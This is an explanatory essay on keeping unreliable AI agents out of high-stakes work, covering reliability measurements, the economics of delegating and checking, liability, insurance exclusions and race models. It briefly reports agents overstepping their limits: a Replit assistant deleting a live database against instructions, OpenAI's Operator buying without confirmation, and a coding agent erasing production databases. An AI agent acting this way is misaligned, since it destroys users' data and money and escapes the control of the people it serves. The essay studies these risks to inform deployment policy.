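# Keeping Unreliable AI out of Consequential Tasks: Whether Restrictions Last

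## What it means to restrict unreliable AI to low-stakes tasks

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft a letter telling a customer that a refund is on its way. With access to the payment system, the same model can also send the money. If the draft names the wrong amount, a clerk who reads it can fix the figure in seconds. If the model sends the wrong amount, somebody has to notice the error and ask for the money back, and may never get it. The two tasks use the same model and differ only in the consequences of its errors.

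Many plans for using imperfect AI rely on that difference. A company, a developer or a government lets the system do work in which mistakes do little harm and keeps it out of work in which they could do serious harm, at least until it improves. Employers have long treated trainees this way. But a system good enough to draft letters soon seems good enough to send money, and the people who profit from it have reasons to let it do so. Whether the restriction lasts, and what causes it to change if it doesn't, depends on economics, competition and law as much as on technology.

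Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently it does a task correctly and how severe its failures are. A consequential, or high-stakes, task is one in which an error causes large or irreversible loss. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools rather than only producing text. A restriction is any rule or technical limit that prevents some uses of a system, whoever sets it.

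### The dimensions of scope

Deployment scope covers which tasks people give a system, how much authority it has to act, how closely people supervise it and how much work it handles. At a refund desk, the stakes are the size of the payments. With the least authority, the system drafts letters; with more, it proposes payments that a clerk releases; with the most, it issues payments itself. A clerk may read every case, one case in fifty, or only the cases that customers complain about.

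These dimensions can change separately, so it is easy to miss an expansion of the AI's role. A firm can keep its rule that a clerk approves every refund and still change the arrangement completely by raising the clerk's caseload from twenty a day to two thousand. Errors that cost little individually also add up as volume grows. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong makes about one mistake a week at twenty refunds per working day, and a hundred mistakes a day at ten thousand. Copies of one model share its flaws, so those hundred errors may well all be the same mistake.

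### Capability without reliability

Restricting a capable AI system makes sense mainly because capability and reliability do not always rise together. The clearest evidence of this is in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an ongoing set of measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the AI agent on it several times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time.

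*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, relays METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The model could complete tasks 2 hours 17 minutes long at a 50% success rate, but only 25 minutes long at 80%. The higher success rate cuts the task length by a factor of more than five, and even 80% is too low for any firm to let an agent pay out money.

METR reports no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. Extending the GPT-5 curve through its two known points gives about half a minute at 99%, but nobody has measured this. Fithian's (2026) reanalysis of METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason to distrust the estimate. It found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between 2-minute and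 30-minute tasks. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in that range, where a small change in the required success rate changes the horizon a lot. The 50% horizon is also uncertain. METR (2026) put it at 214 minutes on a larger set of tasks, with a confidence interval from 117 to 480, and then corrected its fitting method in March. The gap between the horizons is real, but its exact size is very uncertain.

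An agent with an 80% success rate may always succeed on four-fifths of its tasks and always fail on the rest, or it may have an 80% chance of success on every task. In the first case, a deployer can find out which tasks the agent fails and stop assigning them to it. In the second, an error can occur on any task, so the only protection is to keep the agent away from all high-stakes tasks. GPT-5 falls between these two cases. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

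Tax work supplies a worse case. Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*, a newsletter essay, cites TaxBench, a test that draws on real client questions, where the best model succeeded on about 78% of tasks in a single try and on about 29% in five tries out of five. Multiply 0.78 by itself five times and the result is 0.29, exactly what a fully erratic agent would score. (It is a suspiciously neat match, and the makers of the test may have derived the second number from the first.)

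In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University set out to measure this property separately from accuracy. They ran each task five times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the consistency for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.36, though both are 80% accurate.

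Consistency is one of four dimensions that the group borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. Robustness is whether performance holds up when a tool breaks, a data format changes or somebody rephrases the instruction. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety, defined narrowly, is how often the agent breaks a task's rules and how much harm follows. The overall score averages the first three and leaves safety out, because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1%.

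The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of 165 general research and office tasks, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Newer models estimate their own chances of success more accurately on average and break fewer rules. But they remain inconsistent from run to run, larger models often more so than smaller ones, and many still perform worse when a request is reworded. Across all the models, the most common violation on τ-bench was an incorrect charge or refund.

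This evidence is narrow. It comes from two benchmarks, each run with a single software set-up, and an AI model judged the safety violations. The airline benchmark has only 26 usable tasks. The evidence makes the finding that reliability lags believable, but how fast reliability is catching up is much less clear, as the Princeton group acknowledges. In *New Paper*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't believe that projection, because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before. They think agents working alone on high-stakes tasks would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering.

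METR interprets its own data more optimistically. Its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same of horizons set at higher success rates. On that view, reliability trails capability by a roughly fixed delay. GPT-5's two horizons are about two and a half doublings apart. On the task set that produced them, METR's doubling times were 109 days for models since 2024 and 165 days for models since 2023. Within roughly nine to thirteen months, then, a later model should complete tasks at an 80% success rate that GPT-5 completed at 50%. A restriction based on task length would therefore be temporary.

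Records from inside AI companies are evidence against applying that schedule to real work. The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with company data on actual research tasks. The 80% horizon reaches about 4 hours on METR's chart, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but he puts it at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure in the AI's favour. Progress on such work is still quick. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varies widely by type of work, though, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. METR's November 2026 update suggests one reason. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot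 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse where success depends on judgment than where a program can check the answer, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful.

### Within its ability and still too risky

Researchers call AI capability "jagged" because a model may do one task well and fail at another that looks no harder. Chawla, Singh and colleagues argue in *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains* that risk is also jagged, but varies across tasks in a different pattern from capability. A task that a model can do well may still be a bad one to give it, because a rare failure would be ruinous or hard to spot, or because someone gains by provoking a failure.

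Six AI models rated 609 tasks from 27 computer occupations in O*NET, an American database of job descriptions. They scored each task from 0 to 5, once for the added risk of using AI alongside an expert and once for the reward, meaning the time or money saved at equal quality after accounting for the expert's checking. Average reward ranged from 2.70 to 4.13 across occupations, and average risk from 1.50 to 4.16. Health informatics specialists and document management specialists had nearly the same average reward (3.71 and 3.74) but quite different average risk (3.58 and 2.69). Of the 74 high-risk tasks, most of them in cybersecurity, 71 had medium or high reward. A restriction has to keep unreliable AI out of these 71 tasks, which are also the ones a deployer will most want to use it for again.

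The ratings are AI models' opinions. Six human experts agreed with 93% of the risk scores in a sample, but they saw the models' scores and reasoning first, which makes it easy to agree. The further claim that better models will shrink the risks from incompetence while the risks from attackers persist or grow is an argument that a single round of ratings can't test.

It is still a good argument for the refund desk, where some customers will try to talk the agent into paying them. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their measurements, so an agent could score well on all four dimensions and still be easy to deceive.

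### Who can set a restriction

Restrictions come from several places, and each has its own means of enforcement and its own blind spot.

| Who sets it | What they can enforce | Where their reach ends |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Trained-in refusals, terms of use, limits on who gets access, closed accounts | Knows little about what customers connect the model to; cannot recall a model that anyone may download |
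| Maker of a product, through its defaults | Confirmation before a payment, spending caps, read-only access | Users can often change the setting |
| Employer | Which accounts and tools the system can reach, sign-off rules, discipline | Staff can turn to AI tools of their own |
| Profession | Standards of practice, loss of a licence | Binds members only |
| Legislature, with its regulators and courts | Bans, approval before use, fines, liability for harm | Acts slowly and has to find the breach |

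Instructing an AI system not to do something is a weaker restriction than removing its ability to do it. Rabanser and colleagues recall that an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it, and that Operator, an OpenAI agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Neither could have happened if the assistant had lacked write access and Operator had lacked a payment card. Law can restrict AI use less directly by making someone liable for the harm. Chawla and colleagues favour liability because it gives firms a reason to audit their systems, but they warn that if it is assigned carelessly, a human operator who had no real control over the system gets the blame.

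### Earned expansion and erosion

Scope often widens, and sometimes it should. An earned expansion is a widening that follows evidence that the system is reliable enough for the new task. Erosion is a widening without such evidence. It can happen by repeal, if the refund desk abolishes its cap on payments; by exception, if the desk waives the cap for the holiday rush; by non-enforcement, if the cap stays in place but the clerk approves everything unread; or by evasion, if colleagues run cases through a chatbot on their own phones.

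An expansion of an AI's scope is earned if evidence that it is reliable at the new task came first; otherwise, the restriction has eroded. A good record on the old task is weak evidence, given how much OpenAI's agents vary from one kind of research work to another. Lower wage bills and happy customers are also weak evidence, because they show that the system is useful rather than reliable. A firm that lets an agent handle payments before it has evidence of reliability at that task has let its restriction erode, even if it hears few complaints and the agent later proves excellent.

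An agent can often build a record on work it is not yet allowed to do. For example, it could propose a decision on every refund for three months while a clerk decides each case without seeing the proposal, and the firm could then compare the two. Rabanser and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its test environment. The method is less practical when failures are rare, because it needs so many trials. A thousand trials without a serious error are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate as high as about 3 in 1,000. Showing 99.999% reliability at the same confidence would take about 300,000 trials without a serious error. Somebody therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough for the worst and rarest failures, and that person may be under pressure to decide quickly.

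A restriction can also be too tight. If clerks get ten refunds in a thousand wrong and the agent would get one wrong, keeping the agent out causes nine more wrong refunds per thousand. The Princeton group's threshold of 99.9% or more isn't based on how well people do the same job. That comparison matters far more where errors can kill people, as in the dispute over robotaxis' crash records. Error counts alone can't settle whether to restrict an agent, because one that fails less often than a clerk may fail in ways no clerk would, such as paying the same customer four hundred times in a night.

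## Economic models of one deployer's choice

A firm deciding which cases an agent may handle alone can start by comparing costs. A person costs more per case but makes fewer errors. The break-even loss is the loss per error at which the two cost the firm the same. If an error costs less than this, the agent is cheaper because the labour it saves outweighs the losses from its extra errors. Otherwise, the person is at least as cheap. A firm that cares only about its own costs will give the agent every task where the loss per error is below break-even.

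### The break-even loss

Suppose a person handles a case for *h* dollars with error rate *q*, and the AI handles it for *a* dollars with error rate *p*. Each error causes a loss *L*. The firm pays a fraction *s* of that loss, its liability share, and customers, insurers or strangers pay the rest. The firm's expected cost per case is *h* + *sqL* with the person and *a* + *spL* with the AI. If the AI is cheaper to run but makes more errors, it costs the firm less as long as

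*L* < (*h* − *a*) / (*s*(*p* − *q*)).

Suppose a refund clerk costs $20 a case and gets 1% of cases wrong, while an AI agent costs 50 cents and gets 3% wrong. The agent saves $19.50 a case but makes two more errors per hundred cases. If the firm pays the whole loss from each error, the agent saves it money as long as that loss is below $975 ($19.50 divided by 0.02). If the firm pays only a fifth of the loss, the threshold rises to $4,875. When the loss is between those two figures, a firm that pays a fifth saves money by using the agent, but the firm and its customers together pay more than they would with the clerk.

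The boundary can also move for a good reason. If a better agent gets 1.5% of cases wrong, the boundary under full liability rises from $975 to $3,900. Halving the agent's error rate quadruples the boundary because the boundary depends on the gap between the agent's error rate and the clerk's, which shrinks from two percentage points to half a point. Once the agent errs no more often than the clerk, it is cheaper at any stakes. The change counts as earned expansion if somebody has measured the lower error rate on the new cases.

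But a firm that cut its liability share to a quarter, for instance by rewriting its customer contracts, would reach the same $3,900 boundary with the old agent. Its accounts would look equally good either way. The price of the AI has little effect, because even a free agent would raise the boundary only from $975 to $1,000.

The formula assumes that an agent's error costs as much as a clerk's, that courts treat the two alike, and that the firm cares only about the average loss. The first assumption fails when an agent repeats one mistake all night, and the last fails when a loss is big enough to bankrupt the firm.

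### When checking pays

The firm can also pay someone to check the agent's decisions before the money goes out. Suppose a review costs $6 a case and each error costs $3,000, of which the firm pays a fifth. Without review, the agent's errors cost an average of $90 a case, of which the firm pays $18. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors prevents $72 of the loss and saves the firm $14.40, more than the $6 fee. A reviewer who catches 30% saves the firm only $5.40, so the firm drops the review, even though it would save society $27 a case.

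The table compares the options, leaving out the small cost of correcting the errors that a reviewer catches.

| Who handles the case | Errors that get through | Cost to the firm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 1% | $26.00 | $50.00 |
| Agent, unchecked | 3% | $18.50 | $90.50 |
| Agent, reviewer catches 80% | 0.6% | $10.10 | $24.50 |
| Agent, reviewer catches 30% | 2.1% | $19.10 | $69.50 |

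With a good reviewer, the checked agent is the best choice for everyone, and it makes fewer uncaught errors than the clerk. With a poor reviewer, the firm runs the agent unchecked, even though keeping the clerk would be better for society. The firm stops using review once the catch rate falls below a third, but review is worth its fee to society until the rate falls to about 7%. Reviewers tend to become less attentive when errors are rare, so a firm's catch rate can start above a third and later fall below it.

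A more accurate agent can raise the total cost to society. Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 3% to 1.2%. The good reviewer would now save the firm $5.76 a case, less than the $6 fee, so the firm stops the reviews. The share of cases with uncaught errors then rises from 0.6% to 1.2%, and the total cost to society rises from $24.50 to $36.50 a case. A cheap AI checker that removed 60% of the agent's errors would have much the same effect, because the human reviewer would then catch too few errors to justify the fee.

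Inside a firm, the person who decides whether to check AI's work is often an employee with private reasons not to. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses how much of a task to delegate to AI and how hard to check the result. The institution has a larger stake in success than the worker does, but the worker bears the effort. For any given level of checking, the worker's payoff is linear in the amount delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. The worker therefore does the task by hand, delegates it without checking, or delegates it and checks the result, and a tiny difference in ability can change the choice.

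In one illustrative case, the AI succeeds on 65% of tasks and the worker on 75%. If the worker can't spot any of the AI's errors and doing a task by hand takes 1.3 units of effort, the worker does it by hand, which is worth about 7.1 units to the institution. At 1.5 units of effort, the worker delegates everything, and the value to the institution drops to 4.9. The worker has made no mistake and holds no false belief about the AI. As AI becomes more capable, more workers who are poor at checking its output switch to delegating, even while it is still less accurate than they are.

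The sudden flip depends on the straight-line payoff. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises steeply with the amount delegated, workers shift gradually, though some still delegate more than is good for the institution. Rewarding visible checking widens the range of workers who check. Only as an illustration of how real data could be used in the model, they take one clinician's diagnoses of 38 patients. Working alone, the clinician diagnosed 17 correctly and the AI 14. With the AI, the clinician diagnosed 15 correctly in about a third less time. In the model, these results imply a catch rate of about 9%. The sample is far too small to test anything, but an 80% catch rate is also an assumption.

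### Why savings appear before safety

All these calculations need an error rate, and the rate of rare, severe failures is the hardest number to estimate. After a hundred refunds, the firm knows it has spent $50 instead of $2,000, but it knows almost nothing about a failure that happens once in ten thousand cases.

If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* cases in a row without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For small rates, that chance falls to 5% when *f* times *n* is about 3. So *n* cases without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, any failure rate above roughly 3/*n*. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure, or seven months of work for a desk that handles 200 refunds a day.

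A firm needs more evidence when failures cause larger losses. If it pays for every loss and wants to be confident that severe failures cost less per case than the $19.50 the agent saves, it needs one clean case for every $6.50 of loss per failure. For a failure that costs $195,000, that is 30,000 clean cases. A firm that pays a fifth of the loss could stop after 6,000. A firm with a low liability share therefore demands less evidence as well as less checking.

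The test is also easy for a good agent to fail. An agent that fails once in 20,000 cases has half the target failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. If it fails once, the firm needs about 47,000 cases in total to reach the same conclusion. Meanwhile, the savings from using the agent add up every week, and a manager who wants to wait can't point to a comparable benefit.

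Worse, the rule applies only to the version of the agent that the firm tested. A supplier may replace the model before the seven months are up. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a long report on insuring AI agents, expect statistics on past losses to lag behind the technology for this reason. They propose that insurers rely partly on performance tests and deliberate attacks. Such tests can expose weaknesses far faster than waiting for ordinary cases to go wrong, although they can't say how often those weaknesses will matter in daily use. (The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject.)

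### Two cost curves and four zones

The refund desk example covers one task at one moment. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the comparison to the whole economy and ask how it changes as AI improves. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) They argue that the bottleneck will be people's capacity to check what AI does.

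Catalini and colleagues rank all tasks from easiest to hardest to automate, giving each a position *i* between 0 and 1. Automating a task costs *i*/*K*, where *K* is computing power and accumulated knowledge, so every task gets cheaper to automate as *K* grows. Verifying a task costs *wt*/*S*, where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right, and *S* is the expert's stock of experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds and a bad investment after years. They count the whole wait as a cost because whoever approves the work remains responsible until the result is in.

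A firm automates a task if automation costs less than the wage. It can afford to verify the task if verification costs less than *B*, the most it is willing to spend on checking. These two thresholds divide tasks into four zones.

| Zone | Automation | Verification | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Cheap | Affordable | Short pieces of code that a program can test |
| Runaway risk | Cheap | Unaffordable | Corporate strategy, where the result takes years to appear |
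| Human artisan | Costly | Affordable | Repairing an old roof |
| Pure tacit | Costly | Unaffordable | Deciding which unproven line of research to back |

Restrictions matter most in the runaway risk zone, where the agent is cheap enough to use but too expensive for anyone to check, and firms use it anyway. Its work may also score well on every available measure without being what people wanted, and in a task with slow feedback the harm can build up for years.

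The zones grow and shrink over time. More computing power moves tasks into the two automated zones, but verification depends on experience, which people gain by doing the work. In the model, the long-run stock of experience equals the time people spend on real and simulated practice divided by the rate at which skills fade. If AI removes half of that practice and nothing replaces it, the stock eventually halves and, at unchanged wages, verification costs double. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". When experts correct an AI system, they also create training data that helps automate their own field.

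The equations support a less pessimistic conclusion than the text around them. More computing power alone enlarges both the safe zone and the runaway zone. The safe zone shrinks only if verification becomes more expensive or budgets fall. The model assumes that automation crowds out human practice and that firms don't pay for enough simulated practice to make up for it, which makes verification more expensive. These assumptions are plausible for jobs that people learn by doing routine work, but they concern training policy as much as AI.

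The argument about budgets is more directly relevant to one deployer. In section 6.3 of the paper, a firm chooses its verification budget *B* to minimise

*C*(*B*) + *ℓ*(1 − *τ*)(1 − *v*(*B*))*N*.

*C*(*B*) is what the firm spends on checking. *N* is the amount of work it gives to agents, *v*(*B*) is the share of that work it can verify, and *τ* is how closely the agents follow human intentions. The last term is the amount of unchecked work that departs from those intentions, multiplied by *ℓ*, what the firm pays per unit of such work. The firm raises its budget until another dollar of checking saves exactly one dollar of liability. As *ℓ* approaches zero, so does the liability term, and the cheapest policy is to check as little as possible.

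The same is true of the refund desk. The good reviewer prevents $72 of loss per case, and the firm saves $72 times its share of the liability. If that share falls below about 8%, the firm drops even a reviewer who catches four errors in five, although neither the agent nor the reviewer has become worse.

The model also implies that a firm will want to check more as it gives agents more work, because it has more to lose. Growing use therefore doesn't erode checking by itself, but better-behaved agents reduce the incentive to check, as at the desk whose agent improved to 1.2%. Catalini and colleagues call this part of the paper a sketch and promise a full treatment later. They also expect verification to survive where failure is expensive for the deployer, as in health care, finance and defence. Pressure from rival firms is an additional influence on how much a firm checks.

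### Can human checking keep up?

The pessimistic conclusion depends on the idea that human checking can't grow as fast as AI output. Part of that is true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as human verification only until someone turns it into a measurable procedure. Once a program can run the check, they reclassify it as ordinary automated work, so any checking that scales stops counting as human verification.

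In practice, a lot of checking scales. The paper's examples are mathematical proofs and protein structures, which people can confirm without understanding how the AI found them. A firm can also choose work that is easy to check, or redesign a task so that errors show up sooner. At the refund desk, an automatic comparison with the original purchase would catch many wrong amounts at almost no cost. Such a comparison wouldn't help much where success depends on judgment, which is also where METR found AI systems weaker.

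Sampling helps in a more limited way. If a firm checks 3,000 random cases and finds no errors, the failure rate is unlikely to exceed about 1 in 1,000, whether the desk handles a hundred thousand refunds or a hundred million. Measuring average quality therefore costs little more at high volume. But a firm that checks one case in fifty will stop at most 2% of the errors before the money leaves. That is enough if the firm can reverse the errors it misses, but it offers almost no protection against an error that would ruin somebody.

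Sorting cases by value partly solves this problem. With the unimproved agent and the good reviewer, a $6 review pays for itself when an error would cost society more than $250. A firm that pays a fifth of the loss will review only cases where an error would cost society more than $1,250. Reviewers can then handle far more volume, if large losses come from cases that look large beforehand. Sorting misses cases that look small but can cause large losses, such as a small refund that opens an account to a fraudster.

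Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools and simulated training can extend human checking. They are much more doubtful about using AI to check other AI systems, because models with similar training may share blind spots. An AI checker that approves the agent's mistakes lowers the apparent cost of verification while the errors continue. The severity of this problem depends on how often the agent and the checker fail together, which a firm can measure by planting known errors.

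The assumption is therefore strongest for tasks with slow feedback, irreversible losses and no warning signs, and weak for the large amount of other work. A restriction is meant to keep unreliable AI out of the first kind of task, so the cases where the assumption is weak do more to make ordinary automation safe than to help the restriction last.

### Liability, insurance and payment guarantees

A firm's share of liability depends on courts, contracts and insurance. Air Canada bore the whole loss when it had to honour a bereavement discount that its chatbot had invented. *The coverage gap*, an aicentral newsletter article, discusses this case alongside much larger claims. Responsibility is less clear in more complicated cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the standard economic rule that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply. It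 finds that current law often exposes the employee who approves the final step to liability, but not the designer of the component that caused the error, and that no country has yet allocated this liability deliberately.

Insurance changes how much of the loss from an AI error a firm bears. Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they could cover its errors by default, which insurers call silent coverage. Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still silent in March 2026. Suppose that such a policy pays 80% of a firm's losses and the premium doesn't depend on whether the firm uses an agent. In the refund example, the firm then acts as if its liability share were a fifth, and its boundary is $4,875. If the insurer excludes AI losses, the firm pays in full and the boundary drops to $975. An exclusion can thus narrow the agent's scope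 even if no regulator or developer restricts it.

American insurers have begun to do this. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as defamation, while narrower forms remove only some of that cover. These forms matter more to a firm whose chatbot explains how to install a heater than to one whose chatbot handles refunds. But aicentral reports that W. R. Berkley proposed wording for other corporate policies that would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, but said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. By Trout and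 colleagues' count, state regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed.

An exclusion changes a firm's behaviour only if the firm notices it. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* warns that a business may renew what looks like the same insurance and find later that it now excludes AI. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells AI risk data to insurers, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that many companies have already lost cover for AI without buying a replacement. A firm that hasn't noticed the change will keep using its agent as if the old cover applied until an insurer rejects a claim. Ambiguous wording has a similar effect. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh says that broad exclusions could create "real confusion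 and uncertainty".

Other insurers are adding cover. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes cyber insurers that now explicitly cover some AI-related losses, such as security failures and payments made on deepfaked instructions. The limits are often low, and a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written for losses caused by an intruder. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's production databases using valid credentials. No attacker was involved, so such a policy might not have paid. The more authority a firm gives an agent, the less likely such a policy is to pay, and a firm that lets its agent act rather than only draft may be uninsured.

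Specialist AI policies go further, with limits of up to $50 million, according to Trout and colleagues. They also cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed AI adoption because of possible errors, which suggests that insurance could lead many businesses to adopt AI faster. For legal services, *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) argues that insurance could compensate people who receive bad legal advice from AI and, through its premiums, reward providers for accuracy.

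Payment companies can widen scope in the same way. American Express has announced that it "will protect eligible customers from charges related to AI agent error" when they shop with specified agents, as CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reports. Cardholders lose almost nothing if an agent makes a mistake on a covered purchase, so they have much less reason to fear letting it buy something expensive. American Express takes on the loss, which gives it a reason to verify agents' identities and choose which ones qualify. The guarantee isn't evidence that the agents rarely err. In the same report, the founder of Tasklet, which makes business agents, advises against using them for shopping yet. One Tasklet customer asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at Davos, and it got one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford.

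The price of insurance largely determines whether a firm expands the agent's scope on evidence of reliability. If the premium rises with the agent's measured error rate, the firm still pays for errors through the premium, and its boundary stays near $975. Insurance then mainly helps firms that could bear the average loss but not one disaster. If the premium ignores how often the agent fails, the insurer subsidises the agent's use, and the firm expands its scope without that evidence.

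Insurers could gather that evidence faster. With 150 clients that each handle 200 similar cases a day, an insurer could observe 30,000 cases in a day, which would take a single client seven months. But if those clients all use the same model, they may all suffer the same failure. Three suppliers account for more than 80% of the market for the underlying models, according to Trout and colleagues. Infosecurity Magazine cites an executive at the broker Aon as saying that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that ordinary policies exclude failures of the underlying model for now, with separate arrangements for catastrophes.

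The largest losses fall on firms that may be unable to pay them. Suppose an agent saves $19.50 per case but adds a 1-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe to each one. A firm that could pay any loss in full would not use the agent if a catastrophe would cost more than $1.95 million. A firm with only $1 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the agent saves it money whether the catastrophe costs $2 million or $2 billion. Insurance won't correct this unless the law requires the firm to buy it, because a firm that can leave a loss unpaid has little reason to insure against it.

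## Economic models of competition and regulation

So far the refund desk has had no competitors. Now suppose that two companies sell refund handling to online shops. One lets an agent decide every case unchecked, and the other keeps its clerks because it thinks the agent makes too many mistakes. The error rates are the same as before, each error causes a loss of $3,000, and the company that made the error pays a fifth of that loss. A case then costs the first company $18.50 and the second $26. Including the losses that other people bear, a case costs $90.50 with the agent and $50 with the clerks.

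### The firm that abstains

The company with the agent can charge $25 and earn $6.50 a case. If the abstainer matches that price, it loses $1 a case. Once several companies use agents, they compete the price down towards $18.50, at which the abstainer would lose $7.50 a case. The companies that adopted agents then make no more profit than before. For each refund, the shops pay $7.50 less and the people who bear the uncovered losses pay $48 more.

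A company without rivals can keep its clerks and accept $7.50 less profit per case, but a company in a competitive market has no spare profit to give up, so it loses the customer if it keeps its clerks.

The abstainer can still survive if the shops know how reliable each service is and bear some of the losses. The agent's extra errors cost $60 a case on average. A shop that bears an eighth of that loses $7.50, which cancels the price difference, and a shop that bears more will prefer the clerks. But if the losses fall on shoppers or strangers, even a well-informed shop has little reason to pay extra. Shops can learn the ordinary error rates fairly quickly, but not the rate of rare disasters.

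Full liability reverses the price difference, because the agent then costs its owner $90.50 a case while the clerks cost their employer $50. By the break-even formula, a liability share of about a third is enough to remove the agent's advantage. Liability has this effect only if the company knows the agent's true error rate. If it thinks the agent gets 1.2% of cases wrong, it expects to pay $36.50 a case and will undercut the clerks even under full liability. At 200 cases a day, the agent makes six expensive errors a day, so the company will soon correct its estimate, but a mistaken belief about the risk of a rare catastrophe can last much longer.

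A rule that requires every company to use clerks also protects a company that abstains from using the agent, because the price settles near $26 and nobody loses business by complying. But a company that secretly uses the agent earns an extra $7.50 a case, or about $390,000 a year at 200 cases per working day. To deter this, the expected annual penalty has to be larger than that gain.

Improving the agent increases this temptation before the agent is good enough to justify lifting the rule. If its error rate falls from 3% to 2%, the reward for breaking the rule rises from $7.50 to $13.50 a case. The clerks are still better for society, because they cost it $50 a case and the agent costs it $60.50.

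### Races to be first

Caution can hurt a company even more in a race to build a new technology than in price competition. Several companies can share a market when they compete on price, but the first to finish a race may take nearly everything. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much effort to put into safety, which slows it down. The team whose capability minus safety level is highest wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

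In the harshest version of the model, each team regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, on the same scale as safety. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead over the runner-up, because if it chose more, the runner-up could win by cutting its own safety. With *n* teams, the average lead is 1/(*n* + 1), so the average chance of disaster is about 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

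If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams. The chance of disaster then rises with the number of teams, from 50% with two to 80% with five. Knowing how capable the teams are also makes the race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety can decide a race that the teams know to be close. Less hostility between teams reduces the danger. If a rival's safe victory is worth half as much to a team as its own, a leader whose capability is public can maintain twice as much safety.

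The information that makes this race more dangerous is about who is ahead, not about how often a system fails. The teams in the model already know how much risk each level of safety carries. The model also fits a contest to build the first powerful AI better than it fits the market for refund services. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, cites a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues on the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development.

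### Waiting to learn about harm

People often restrict a technology because they don't yet know how dangerous it is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology under this uncertainty. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new one turns out to be disastrous, some of the sectors that use it can't switch back. Their example is a school system that can't get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

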